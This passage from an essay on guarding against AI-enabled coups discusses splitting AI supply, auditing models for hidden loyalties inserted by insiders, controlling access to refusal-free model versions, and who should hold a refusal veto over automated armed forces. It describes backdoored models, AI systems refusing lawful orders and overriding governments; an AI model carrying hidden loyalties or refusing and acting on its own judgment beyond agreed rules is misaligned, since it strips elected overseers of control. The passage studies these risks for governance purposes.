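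Using several suppliers therefore helps most when the forces not involved in a plot would actively stop it. The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. Davidson and colleagues point out that three arms companies that build on the same AI model still have a single point of failure. The Pentagon has AI contracts with several companies, but that alone doesn't divide control of its weapons.

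Independent auditors would examine a model's internal workings and training data to find hidden loyalties before deployment. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. A loyalty inserted by a skilled insider could be harder to find, so Davidson and colleagues also recommend dividing development between teams and having several people review the code. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to detect later tampering, though a fingerprint can't show whether the original was safe.

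They also want AI companies to guard against their own senior executives. Company staff sometimes use versions of a model without its usual refusals, for instance in research. Companies could require several people's permission to access these versions and log every use. Outside auditors, legislators from different parties and independent safety bodies would have access to the most capable systems, though not to every dangerous military function. This would help them notice a plot and give them advice comparable to the plotters' when they tried to stop it.

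Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, would take sharing further by having courts and legislatures use AI to oversee an automated executive, with humans still in charge. A legislative committee might then check millions of machine actions instead of the few it can check now. But it would need the records, which a president with something to hide could classify or order agencies to withhold.

These measures have drawbacks. Multiple reviews slow development, wider access creates more chances for a leak, and logs can become evidence against a company in a lawsuit. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They hope that removing them would at least alert others, and they point out that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon has since shown in its dispute with Anthropic that it can exclude the supplier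 instead. Contract terms therefore offer weak protection unless other suppliers insist on the same ones or legislators make them compulsory.

### Who should hold the veto?

An automated force that always obeys removes the check on rulers, but any attempt to build in refusal gives the force's AI, or whoever trained it, a veto over the state. If one company's model ran most of an elected government's weapons, a few engineers could decide which of the government's orders the army would carry out, and voters couldn't remove those engineers.

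Human soldiers have always had a veto too, and Egypt's generals used theirs to remove an elected president. But soldiers usually have to persuade one another before they use it. At Kafr Qasim and the villages around it, officers under similar orders made different choices. If one model had commanded every platoon, all the villagers might have lived, or the killings might have happened in every village. A mistake in training could also make an entire automated army refuse to defend its country.

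Keeping refusals narrow can reduce this danger. Suppose one order in 10,000 is flagrantly unlawful, and a machine refuses 95 per cent of such orders but also 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. It will make about ten wrong refusals for each correct one, and commanders will soon demand a way to bypass it. Under a narrower rule, the machine might refuse only orders to attack unarmed people, arrest legislators or block an election, for example. If that cuts wrong refusals to one in 100,000 lawful orders, about nine refusals in ten will be correct. But the machine would then obey orders in less obvious cases, including many of the small steps by which leaders dismantle a democracy.

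A narrow refusal rule should also limit what a machine may do after it refuses. Declining to shoot a crowd gives an AI system much less power than arresting the president who gave the order. Because inaction can also help a small group of plotters, Davidson and colleagues suggest a middle course in which an AI system alerts independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Humans would then decide how to respond, if the warning reached them in time and they still had forces willing to act.

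The trainer's influence would be smaller if a legislature set the grounds for refusal in public, several outside groups tested whether the model followed them, and no company could secretly change them. What the machines refused would then depend mainly on the law, much as a soldier's duty to refuse does. Some details would have to stay secret so that enemies couldn't exploit them, for instance by placing weapons beside people a machine wouldn't attack, but legislators from all parties could still see the full rules.

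Somebody must also settle disputes about a refusal, and an independent court could do this. A refusal that the president can override provides no check on him, but if nobody can override it, the machine's decision is final. In domestic operations, a machine could pause until a judge ruled, while air defences kept operating under rules agreed in advance. Courts are better suited to this than AI companies because they hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. But they are slow, and a plotter could cut their communications or use an emergency to bypass them.

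This would also give judges a new power. Courts have always needed other people to enforce their decisions, but an automated force might obey them directly. A ruler would then have a much stronger reason to capture the courts. Poland's governing party took control of the country's constitutional court within about 14 months of winning the 2015 election, without using soldiers. Requiring both a court and an opposition-led legislative committee to lift a refusal would make capture harder, but it would also let either one stop a lawful government from using force at home.
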